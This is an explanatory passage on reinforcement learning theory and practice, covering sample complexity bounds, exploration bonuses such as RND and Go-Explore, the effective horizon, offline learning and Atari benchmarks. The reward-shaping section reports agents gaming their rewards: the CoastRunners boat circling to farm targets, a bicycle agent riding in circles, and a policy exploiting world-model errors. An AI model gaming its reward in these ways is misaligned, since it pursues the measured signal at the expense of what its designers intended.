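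No method can do much better than this logarithm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives an upper bound of order √(AT log N), and a nearly matching lower bound, for a version in which an adversary sets the losses and N "experts" recommend actions. The lower bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) combines log N / log A separate bandit problems, with one expert for every way of choosing an action in each problem. Four actions and 4¹⁰⁰ experts give 100 problems, like the clinic's 100 types of patient. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) closes the remaining gap by showing that the exact order is √(AT log(N/A)).

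A learner that needs few trials may still need too much computation. A program that kept a separate score for each of 10⁶⁰ policies, for example, could never run. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) instead assumes that the learner can draw sample contexts and call a subroutine that finds the lowest cost any policy achieves on given data. The number of calls its algorithm needs is polynomial in T, A and log N. The algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T, whereas the bounds for earlier algorithms of this kind grew as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000.

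Longer tasks weaken the argument. A clinic's random treatment agrees with a given policy one time in four, but 20 random moves in the maze all agree with a given policy only once in 4²⁰, or about a trillion, episodes. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of episodes needed to learn from whole random episodes as A^H log N / ε². For the maze at 5% accuracy, that is about 10¹⁸ episodes. Taking the logarithm reduces N from 10¹²⁰⁴ to 2,773, but A^H is still far too large.

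In the maze, the next state depends only on the present square, move and step, so the agent can learn from one episode what happens on the way to square 57, learn from another what happens after it, and join the two. One observation of a move to the right on square 57 at a given step helps evaluate every policy that makes this move there at that step, however the agent reached the square. By joining such pieces, UCBVI can calculate the score of a route it has never followed in full.

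Jia and colleagues compare three ways to learn: try every policy, use whole random episodes, or learn each state-action pair separately. Ignoring logarithms, the most efficient of these needs a number of trials equal to the smallest of N, A^H and HSA, divided by ε². In the maze, the three numbers are 10¹²⁰⁴, about 10¹² and 8,000. The paper also cites a proof that, for some sets of policies, every learner needs at least the smallest of N, A^H and SA, divided by ε², even with a simulator. If such a task has enough states and steps, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of policies. The simplest case is a prize behind one of N identical doors, since each wrong door rules out one policy and gives no information about the rest.

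Many sets of policies lie between these extremes. In an example from Jia and colleagues, each policy presses a button in exactly one state and does nothing everywhere else. The number of states, and therefore of policies, can be arbitrarily large, and the general formula then gives 2^H/ε² episodes. But any episode contains at most one press, so the learner can use one policy that presses at step 1 whatever the state, another that presses at step 2, and so on. These H policies produce data about every policy in the set, and the learner needs only on the order of H³/ε² episodes. With 20 steps, the factor multiplying 1/ε² falls from about a million to 8,000.

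Jia and colleagues generalise the example with a measure they call spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that a set of policies can together reach at any one step in the least favourable deterministic environment. With a simulator, a learner can succeed with a reasonable number of samples exactly when this number is small. Without one, an agent must reach states by acting from the start, and some sets with a small spanning capacity then require more episodes than any polynomial in the relevant quantities. Zhang and colleagues find no such increase for ordinary tables, so the difficulty of reaching a state matters more when the learner relies on a restricted set of policies to avoid visiting every state.

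### What the worst case leaves out

A minimax bound must hold for the hardest task of a given size, in which every square may follow its own rules. The real maze has one rule for slipping, and an agent that knew this could estimate one failure rate instead of hundreds. AlphaGo Zero visited only a tiny fraction of the positions in Go, so it must have applied what it learned in some positions to others, which the table formulas do not account for. These formulas also assume a safe restart after every episode, so they do not cover irreversible mistakes.

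Some tasks need fewer trials because they have many good answers. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, consider a bandit with n actions, m of which are within ε of the best. In the standard theory, the number of trials needed is proportional to n. Under a definition that they argue fits practice better, it is proportional to n/m, since a small random sample of actions will probably contain a good one. With 1,000 actions of which 100 are good enough, the factor is 10 instead of 1,000.

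Randomness also makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret depends on the variance of the task, which the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance. If the environment has almost no randomness, the part of the bound that grows with the number of episodes nearly vanishes. The rest is of order SAH², or 160,000 in total for a maze of this size with a floor that never slips.

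The average loss then falls below 5% of the maximum return after about 160,000 episodes instead of 3.2 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For 1%, it takes 800,000 instead of 80 million. The reduction grows with the accuracy required, because the agent no longer has to repeat each test to average out luck. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the remaining SAH² on every task, so even without randomness the number of episodes needed still rises in proportion to the number of states and actions.

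## Why does random trying fail on long tasks?

The formulas above describe learners that choose their tests carefully, but DQN and many other practical agents explore by taking some actions at random. Until such an agent receives its first reward, it has little information about which actions are better, and on a long task it may never receive a reward.

### The combination lock

Theorists illustrate the problem with a task built like a combination lock. At each of H steps, one of A actions is right, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it gets every step right and 0 otherwise. With four actions and 20 steps, random trying needs 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², episodes on average to find the reward once. At 2.8 million steps per second, the speed of the fastest driving simulator described earlier, the search would take three months. A lock with 30 steps would take about 390,000 years.

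Now suppose the agent can see how far it got before its first error. It can repeat the actions it knows to be right and then try an untested one at the first unsolved position. Each position has four actions, so it needs at most 4 × 20 = 80 episodes. Like the random agent, it receives 0 reward until the lock opens, but it learns from the states it passes through.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites a general bound that agrees with this count. In a task without randomness, an optimistic algorithm needs at most about S × A × H steps, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. With 20 positions, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, that is 1,600 steps, or 80 episodes.

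An ordinary bicycle lock is harder because you can't tell when the first three digits are right. In the equivalent task, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and none of these states shows whether the sequence began well. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every learner, there is a task of this kind in which it must try about half of all sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. With four actions and 20 steps, that is 550 billion episodes. Directed exploration therefore helps only if the states contain some information about which actions to try.

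### Looking for what is new

A common way to direct an agent is to reward it for reaching unfamiliar states. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which the agent learns from the environment's reward plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits n to a state, for example as 1/√n. If the agent has been at the lock's first position 100 times and at the seventh only once, the bonus is 0.1 at the first and 1 at the seventh. The agent learns to return to the seventh position, and from there it sometimes reaches the eighth, where the bonus is again high. The optimism bonuses of UCBVI have a similar effect.

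Counting works only if the agent meets the same state repeatedly, but in a video game it rarely sees the same screen twice. Pseudo-counts instead use a model to estimate how likely each screen is, given the screens so far. The change in that estimate after the screen appears once more replaces the count, so a new screen that resembles many earlier ones is treated as familiar.

In other methods, a neural network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent receives a larger bonus where the prediction is worse. This works as long as the errors shrink with experience. But if the environment contains a television showing random static, the predictions never improve, and the agent may keep watching the static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

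Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, gives the network something predictable to learn. One network, with random settings that never change, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen. Its error is low on familiar screens and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the second network on zeros mixed with one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as they included more examples of it.

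They also let the agent count novelty it might find after a "game over". Otherwise, it would avoid any difficult jump that might kill it, although a player who dies loses only the time needed to get back. They did not do this for the game's points, because an agent could then collect an early reward, die on purpose and do so again and again. In one episode they recorded, several peaks in the novelty bonus came when the agent lost a life. This is harmless in a game, but the same bonus would give a physical robot a reason to seek out unusual accidents.

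### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, released in 1984, became the standard test of exploration. The player climbs through rooms full of deadly obstacles and collects keys and other objects. Even in perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In the usually quoted scores, DQN got 0 points and a professional human game tester got about 4,400.

Agents with pseudo-counts found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues trained most of their RND agents for 1.97 billion frames, a little over a year of play. When they withheld the game's points and gave the agent only the bonus, one run found 21 rooms. Four out of five runs with the same settings reached a best score of 6,700. With the points, their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. It was the first agent whose average score, usually given as about 8,000,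 beat the average human's without using demonstrations or the game's internal state.

Bonuses work less well on long routes, because an agent that still takes random actions can fail before it reaches the area it is meant to explore. Suppose an agent has learned the whole combination of a lock with four actions per step but picks a random action 10% of the time. It opens a 20-step lock in 21% of episodes and a 200-step lock in about one in six million. Bonuses also run out, so if an agent uses up the bonus on the route to a promising area and then leaves, it has no incentive to return.

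Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber published in 2019, addresses both difficulties. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached. Two screens count as the same place if they look alike when shrunk to a low resolution. It picks a promising place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then acts at random. If it finds a new place, or a better route to an old one, it updates the archive. The first version returned by restoring a saved state of the game, which requires the weaker kind of simulator that can go back to states already visited. It then trained a policy to imitate the best routes, so that the agent could cope with small random disturbances. A later version learned to return by taking actions in the game instead of restoring a saved state.

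Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points. With hand-coded knowledge of the game, such as the agent's position and room, it averaged over 650,000, and its best run scored nearly 18 million, compared with a human record of about 1.2 million. The exploration methods can't be ranked fairly by these scores, because they differed in how much help and experience they had.

The game is now a routine test. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) used it to compare network designs for a prediction-error bonus. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) treated RND as an established method and used the game to study how trained agents lose skills during further training.

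### Distance in time

Some recent methods measure novelty by time. ETD (2025) estimates how many steps separate two states and rewards the agent for being far from every state it has already visited in the episode. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents C-TeC, which rewards the agent for reaching states from which its future is hard to predict.

C-TeC trains one network on the agent's current state and action and another on later states. Training makes their outputs similar if the later state followed in the same run, and dissimilar if the pair is random. The reward is the distance between the output for the current state and action and the output for a state the agent later reached. Static on a television does not help the networks match pairs, so they learn to ignore it. In a test with such a screen, the agent explored as well as it did without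 one.

In March 2026, Mohamed and colleagues reported tests on three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant" in a maze, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, and an arm that can move a cube between bins. The agents received no reward for any task. The researchers divided space into small cells and counted how many different cells the ant, the humanoid or the cube reached.

| Environment | 30 million steps | 50 million steps | 500 million steps |
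|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 1,119 ± 304 | 1,916 ± 430 | 2,500 ± 300 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 102 ± 11 | 143 ± 34 | 230 ± 40 |
| Arm with a cube | 31,150 ± 3,156 | 40,000 ± 14,000 | 135,000 ± 10,000 |

The ant found 77% of its final number of positions in the first tenth of training, while the arm found 30%. In full-length comparisons, with five runs per method, C-TeC covered more positions than RND, two other bonus methods and random actions. C-TeC and ETD were about equal with the ant, C-TeC was better but less consistent with the humanoid, and ETD was better with the arm. With C-TeC, the humanoid also learned to jump over the maze wall, which it did not learn with any other method. Coverage is only a step towards solving a task, and Mohamed and colleagues leave combining their bonus with task rewards to future work.

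### Why random exploration often works all the same

Agents that explore at random often learn long tasks, though they would almost never do so if every long task were a combination lock. Laidlaw and colleagues investigated why. They listed every state and transition of 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the video-game collection Procgen and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. They then trained DQN and PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, for 5 million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

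In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could find the best policy from the results of random play. It only had to estimate how much reward each action would bring on average if every later action were random, then pick the action with the highest average. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. At the first step, the agent tries each action m times, acting at random for the rest of the task each time, and keeps the action with the highest average total reward. It then repeats this at each later step. If single actions are not enough, it tries every sequence of k actions before acting at random. With A possible actions at each step and a task of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, which equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The smallest value of k + log_A m that gives at least an even chance of finding the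 best policy is called the effective horizon, and it replaces the full length of the task as the exponent.

For the original lock, the effective horizon is about 20. Even after the right first action, a random continuation opens the lock only once in 4¹⁹ attempts, so m must be enormous. But suppose the lock gave a reward of 1 for every right step before the first error, with the total given only at the end. The right first action would then always earn at least 1, and a wrong one would earn 0. Testing each action once at each position would be enough, so the effective horizon would be 1, and random trying would find the combination in 80 episodes. The delay makes no difference here because partial success still affects the final reward.

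A real game can be closer to the second lock. In the Atari game *Freeway*, the player chooses among three actions at each step, and the worst-case formula estimates that learning to play the first 50 steps takes about 10²⁵ steps of training. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which lowers the estimate to about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the lower estimate is over a hundred times too high.

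Across the environments that the agents solved, the effective horizon ranked difficulty well. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers of steps was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case formula. Using a cut-off chosen to fit the data, the effective horizon also correctly predicted whether an agent would succeed within 5 million steps in 86% of cases for both algorithms. Always predicting success would have been right in 61% of cases for PPO and 75% for DQN.

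The effective horizon predicts failure where the reward depends on a long, exact sequence of actions, and difficulty where a good plan looks bad under random play. Suppose one path leads to a reward of 1, while another crosses a narrow bridge to a reward of 100. After stepping onto the bridge, the agent must choose the right one of four actions five times in a row or fall off. Random play earns about 0.1 on average from the bridge, so the agent prefers the other path. Testing every sequence of three actions would correct this. The best sequence would cover the step onto the bridge and the first two choices on it, leaving three choices to chance and raising the average to about 1.6. Each further action in the tested sequences multiplies the number of tests by four.

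Laidlaw and colleagues do not extend the effective horizon to environments with randomness or continuous actions, and it does not account for an agent applying what works in one state to similar states. Calculating it requires a full table of the environment, so designers can rarely use it to predict how long training will take. A better starting policy can shorten the effective horizon, because the continuations no longer have to be random. This matters for language models, which a later section covers.

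### When more data is not enough

An agent can also fail at a long task after somebody else has done the exploring. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data without acting. The agent was given up to 1 billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. The four simulated tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving a puzzle with 20 buttons, solving another with 24, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze.

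None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. Their success rates often levelled off well below 100% even as the data grew. A network with 591 million settings, 35 times the usual size, did not solve the problem either. With two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data, which suggests the recordings were adequate.

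Park and colleagues attribute much of the failure on long tasks to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. An error in the estimate for a state near the end of the task therefore passes back to every earlier state. They tested this on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 positions and two actions, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The data covered every action at every position, so the agent had nothing left to explore.

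One version of DQN passed values back one step at a time, and another 64 steps at a time. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock grew. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

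*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error at a state is the sum of the one-step errors along the rest of the route. If those errors are independent and typically 0.1 each, their total over 4,096 steps is typically about 6.4. Jumps of 64 steps leave only 64 errors to add, which reduces the typical total to 0.8. But a longer jump also includes the effects of the recorded actions, even bad ones. If those actions lose an average of 0.002 each, the paper's formula gives a typical error of about 8, more than with single steps. The paper's method extends a jump only through recorded actions whose current estimated value is at least as high as that of several alternatives. It outperformed fixed-length jumps on long robot tasks, although most of its jumps were short.

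Park and colleagues found that longer jumps improved results on many tasks, but that some tasks also required shorter plans. Their method, SHARSA, proposes several intermediate goals, picks the one with the highest estimated value and uses a second policy to reach it. Only SHARSA and a variant made substantial progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered them all. Both rely on recordings that contain good behaviour over short stretches, though the variant does so somewhat less.

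Intermediate goals could help exploration in the same way. Suppose an agent already had four skills that each performed five actions, and one of them was right at each stage of the 20-step lock. It would make four choices instead of 20, and random trying would need 256 episodes on average. The agent would still have to learn those skills or be given them.

When the task is to reach a goal, a method can also combine estimates for the two halves of a route. *Transitive RL* (2025) applies this idea to long robot tasks. According to *GTRL* (2026), the number of update rounds then grows at best with the logarithm of the distance, so a goal 4,096 steps away could take about 12 rounds instead of 4,096.

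### Paying for progress

A designer who knows what progress looks like can add rewards for it, which is called reward shaping. In the lock example, rewarding each right step reduces the number of episodes needed from a trillion to 80.

The gains in practice can be much smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of their 33 grid worlds, and shaping typically changed the number of steps by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. The effective horizon gave some indication of which versions would change more, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, but its predictions of the size of the change were typically off by factors of 2.4 and 12.

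Shaping can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent in a maze gets 0.1 for every step towards an exit 18 steps away, loses nothing for steps back, and receives 1 at the exit, where the episode ends. Going straight to the exit earns 2.8. If an episode can last 100 steps, pacing back and forth for 82 steps and then walking to the exit earns 6.9, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to delay leaving for as long as possible. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

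Potential-based shaping prevents such loops. The designer gives every state a score, and each step adds the change in score to the agent's reward. In the maze, a step back then loses the 0.1 that the step forward gained. If every episode also ends on the same score, the shaping adds the same total to every policy from a given start, so the best policy remains the best. A bad choice of scores can still slow learning. If the scores are based on the straight-line distance to the exit, the agent may learn to walk into a dead end and must then lose reward to get out.

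Designers sometimes shape rewards without realising it. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's points as the reward. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. More training or better exploration would not have corrected this, because the agent was already earning a high reward.

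## What if there are too many situations to visit each one?

A table works for the maze because the agent can return to each of the 100 squares many times. A robot with several joints, or a program that acts on images or text, may never meet exactly the same situation twice.

Suppose a designer builds a table for a machine that measures continuous quantities, and divides each quantity into ten ranges. A cart on a rail has a position and a speed, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 cells, as many as the maze has squares. An arm with five joints has five angles and five speeds, which gives 10¹⁰ cells. With four actions, 20 steps and an accuracy of 5%, the table formula then gives 3.2 × 10¹⁴ episodes instead of 3.2 million. A simulator running 2.8 million steps per second would take about 72 years to complete those episodes. If ten ranges are too coarse and the designer uses twenty, the arm's table needs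 about a thousand times as many cells. The mathematician Richard Bellman named the exponential growth in cells with the number of quantities the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s.

The problem is worse with images and text. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of only 10 by 10 pixels, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. A table also has separate entries for two pictures that differ in one pixel, so nothing the agent learns from one helps it with the other.

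The agent therefore has to generalise, which means using what it learned in one state to act well in others. Belomestny and colleagues describe function approximation as essential in large or continuous spaces. The designer replaces the table with a formula, such as a weighted sum or a neural network, that calculates the value of an action from a description of the state. Each adjustment to the formula changes the estimates for many states at once. This saves trials if those states really are alike in the ways that matter, and misleads the agent if they are not. (A later section covers similarity assumptions in tasks where a wrong guess can do lasting harm.)

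### A formula that fits is not enough

*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) studies tasks with no limit on the number of different observations. Without further assumptions, a learner with A actions and H steps per episode can need on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. With four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.05, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of steps to 40 multiplies this by about a trillion.

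The proof, from *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, uses a task much like the bicycle lock, but with random rewards. The task has only 2H hidden states, but the observations give the agent almost no information about them. The agent therefore has to test each of the A^H sequences of actions separately, and repeat the tests to average out luck. Including the whole history in the state would not help, because every sequence would then lead to its own state, leaving nothing to join together as in the maze.

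The bound holds even if the learner starts with a list of A^H candidate value functions and knows that the correct one is among them. In supervised learning, roughly 11,000 labelled examples would be enough to choose well from such a list, again ignoring constants, because the logarithm of its length is only about 28. But a supervised learner gets its examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent gets no data about important states it never reaches.

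Learning becomes feasible if the observations contain more information. For example, a robot that navigates a building by camera never sees the same picture twice, but every picture shows which corridor it is in. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* gives an algorithm for tasks of this kind, provided that the correct value function is among N candidates and each action has a fixed result. If there are at most M hidden states at any step, the algorithm needs on the order of MA²H⁶ log N/ε³ episodes, however many different pictures there are. With M = 100, this bound is larger than A^H/ε² for 20 steps, but more than a hundred million times smaller for 40 steps.

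### Features and factors

In a linear Markov decision process, the number of features, d, replaces the number of states. Suppose a website has a million pages, and a visitor's next page always follows one of three browsing patterns, which are news, shopping and games. The features of showing an advert on a given page are the probabilities that it leads to each pattern, say 70%, 20% and 10%. If the patterns are worth 5, 2 and 1 on average from then on, the advert's future value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 4. For each remaining step, the learner has to estimate three averages instead of a value for each of the million pages, and a visit to any page helps it estimate them.

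In the general definition, the probabilities of the next state are likewise a weighted sum of d unknown distributions, with the known features as weights. The expected reward is also a weighted sum of the features. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in d and does not depend on the number of states. An ordinary table is the special case where every state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA and the learner gains nothing from using features.

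Other tasks split into parts that barely affect each other. Tian, Qian and Sra give the example of a home robot in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020). The robot can vacuum the floor without affecting how clean the table is. Suppose it keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts, each of which depends only on its own current value and on which of four actions the robot takes. Together the facts make about a billion states, but the robot has only 2 × 4 = 8 combinations of value and action to learn for each fact.

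The algorithm of Tian and colleagues estimates each part separately and multiplies the resulting probabilities. In the regret bound, a sum over the parts replaces the factor √(SA). For the robot, the factor falls from √(4.3 billion), or about 65,500, to 30 × √8, or about 85. The number of episodes needed for a given average loss grows with the square of this factor, so that number falls by a factor of about 600,000. But the learner has to know in advance which facts affect which. It also still plans over all billion states, so it saves trials but not computation.

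### A warning about linear values

In a linear Markov decision process, the value of every policy is a weighted sum of the features. The learner needs only the best policy's values, but assuming that those values alone have this form is not enough to keep the number of samples small. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that on some tasks that meet this weaker assumption, any reliable learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with either the number of features or the number of steps, even with a simulator that can start from any state.

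Their hard task uses the fact that in d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly so. Each action has one of these directions as its list of features. The hidden weights point along one action's direction, which gives that action a higher value than the rest. The other actions have almost equal values, so testing one of them gives almost no information about which action is right.

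In the problem Weisz and colleagues construct, a learner can't easily work backwards from the last step, where it only has to observe immediate rewards. The difference between the right action and the others is exponentially small there, and the randomness in the rewards hides it. The difference is large only near the start, where the learner has not yet worked out what should follow each action.

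Only the rewards in this task are random, and that randomness matters. Weisz and colleagues point out that in a task with no randomness, an earlier method takes suboptimal actions at most d times, however many episodes it plays. Their proof also requires an enormous number of actions, so it does not directly cover a game with 18 joystick positions. It does show that a formula can represent the right answer perfectly and still be of little use for finding it.

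Even when a weighted sum approximately fits the values of all policies, a small error in the fit can greatly increase the number of trials needed. If the fit is accurate to within 0.01 and there are 100 features, a learner can use a manageable number of trials to find a policy whose value is within about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 of the best, ignoring constants and the number of steps. Getting within about 0.01 can again take exponentially many trials.

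### Measuring how much there is to learn

Theorists have looked for a single number they could use to tell when generalisation works. Jiang and colleagues introduced one called the Bellman rank. It is based on the fact that a correct value function's prediction at one step must equal, on average, the reward plus its prediction at the next step. Suppose a candidate function predicts a total reward of 10 at a front door, but entering brings a reward of 2 and leads to a hall where the function predicts 5. The reward plus the next prediction is 7, so the function is off by 3. This difference is called the Bellman error.

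The Bellman rank describes a grid with a row for every policy that could take the agent to a given step and a column for every candidate function. Each cell holds the function's average error in the states that policy reaches at that step. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be calculated by scaling and adding. If the camera robot can be in any of ten corridors, each row is a weighted average of the errors in those ten, so the rank is at most ten even though the grid may have a practically endless number of rows.

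Jiang and colleagues use this in an algorithm called OLIVE. It picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest total reward and follows that candidate's policy for some episodes. If the rewards match the prediction, it stops. Otherwise, it collects more data along the same route and removes every candidate with a clear error there. When the rank is low, only a limited number of routes can reveal new kinds of error, so the search ends soon.

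For a Bellman rank of M, OLIVE needs on the order of M²H³A log(N/δ)/ε² episodes, where δ is the probability of failure. With ten corridors, four actions, 20 steps, 10⁶⁰ candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 180 billion episodes. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this figure by eight instead of a trillion, though the figure itself is no use as a forecast. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because OLIVE has to check each candidate individually and nobody can check 10⁶⁰ of them.

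The eluder dimension measures how long a learner can keep being surprised. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, for each one, some two candidate functions agree closely on all the earlier situations but differ clearly on that one. For weighted sums of two features, it is about two, because two suitable observations determine both weights. For a prize behind one of N doors, it is about N, because any unopened door could still hold the prize.

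Designers can't calculate either number for a large neural network that plays a video game. Jiang and colleagues argue that the tasks in the exponential lower bounds are pathological and that most real problems have much more structure. The success of trained agents supports this, but designers have to find out by experiment how few interactions a network needs.

### Learning more from each interaction

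DQN stores its interactions in a memory called a replay buffer and draws old ones at random to adjust its network. It can reuse old interactions because it estimates how good each action is, regardless of which policy took it. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) defines the replay ratio as the number of adjustments per interaction. DQN's ratio is 0.25, while BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), an algorithm from 2023, works best at 8.

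Raising the ratio alone does not work for long, because a network that trains too heavily on its first few thousand interactions may fit them closely and then adapt poorly to new ones. BBF periodically resets part of its network and retrains it from the buffer, which still holds the old data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important of BBF's techniques, followed by more adjustments per interaction and then the resets. BBF also passes rewards back ten steps at a time at first, to learn faster, and gradually shortens this to three to limit the influence of old, bad actions.

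The best amount of reuse depends on the task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, tried ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on four Atari games. A ratio of 4 beat lower ones in *Alien* and *Amidar*, while *Bank Heist* kept improving with more reuse and *Breakout* did best with little reuse. They also describe a feedback loop that reuse can strengthen. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for the same action on the next, similar-looking screen. The estimate for the first screen is calculated partly from that one, so it rises further. If the agent counts each later reward at 99% of the one before, this loop could inflate the estimate from a single reward of 1 to as much as 100.

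The other way to get more from an interaction is to learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the present state and an action. The agent can then practise on the model's predictions, much as AlphaGo Zero practised using the exact rules of Go, and it needs the real environment only to gather data for the model.

Errors accumulate in a learned model's predictions. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, an imagined run of 15 steps is entirely right 86% of the time, and one of 200 steps only 13%. Some errors are also worse than random noise because the policy learns to exploit them. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall to the exit, the policy will learn to head for the wall. When the agent tries this in reality, it collects data that correct the model, so most of these methods alternate between real and imagined practice.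 Correcting the model this way takes a few seconds of play in a game, but with a physical robot it requires a real collision.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test limits an agent to 100,000 interactions on each of 26 games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), that is 1.85 hours of play per game. DQN had 50 million interactions per game, 500 times as many. As Feigenbaum and colleagues note, the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory, so the test leaves out *Montezuma's Revenge*.

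Researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for *Breakout* of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent that scores 300 points gets 1,036%. If the same agent scores 1,000 points in *Seaquest*, where the human scores about 42,055, it gets 2%. Its mean over the two games is 519%, although it plays *Seaquest* barely better than random. Many papers therefore also give the median or the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

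The first method in the table, SimPLe, was introduced with the test. The table gives the usually quoted scores for EfficientZero and its successor. Both methods learn a model and use it to search through possible continuations before each move. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) presents a variant of Dreamer, a world-model agent that the next part describes.

| Method | Year | Learns a world model | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
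|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Yes | 33% | – | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes | 194% | 109% | – |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Yes | 112% | 47% | 49% |
| BBF | 2023 | No | 225% | 92% | 105% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Yes | 146% | 37% | 64% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | 243% | 129% | – |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | Yes | 157% | 71% | – |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 2026 | No | 180% | 105% | 107% |

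Progress was fast until 2021 and has been modest since. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder in July 2025. Chen and colleagues' 2026 method has a slightly higher interquartile mean than BBF but a lower mean, and their comparison omits both versions of EfficientZero. Their method beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games, so "human-level" play on this test still means losing to the human tester in nearly half the games.

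Some entries also include help for particular games. In *Freeway*, the agent earns a point only by crossing the whole road, which random play almost never achieves within the budget. DyMoDreamer removes nearly all the randomness from the agent's choices in this game only, to keep it from wandering back and forth.

The savings in interactions are much larger than the savings in computation. At its best replay ratio, BBF adjusts its network 800,000 times per game, compared with 12.5 million times for DQN. It uses 500 times fewer interactions but only about 16 times fewer adjustments, and each adjustment involves a larger network. World models can be even slower to train. On one graphics processor, DIAMOND needed 75 hours to learn *Breakout* from less than two hours of play, and EMERALD, the method that *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* proposes, needed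 17 hours.

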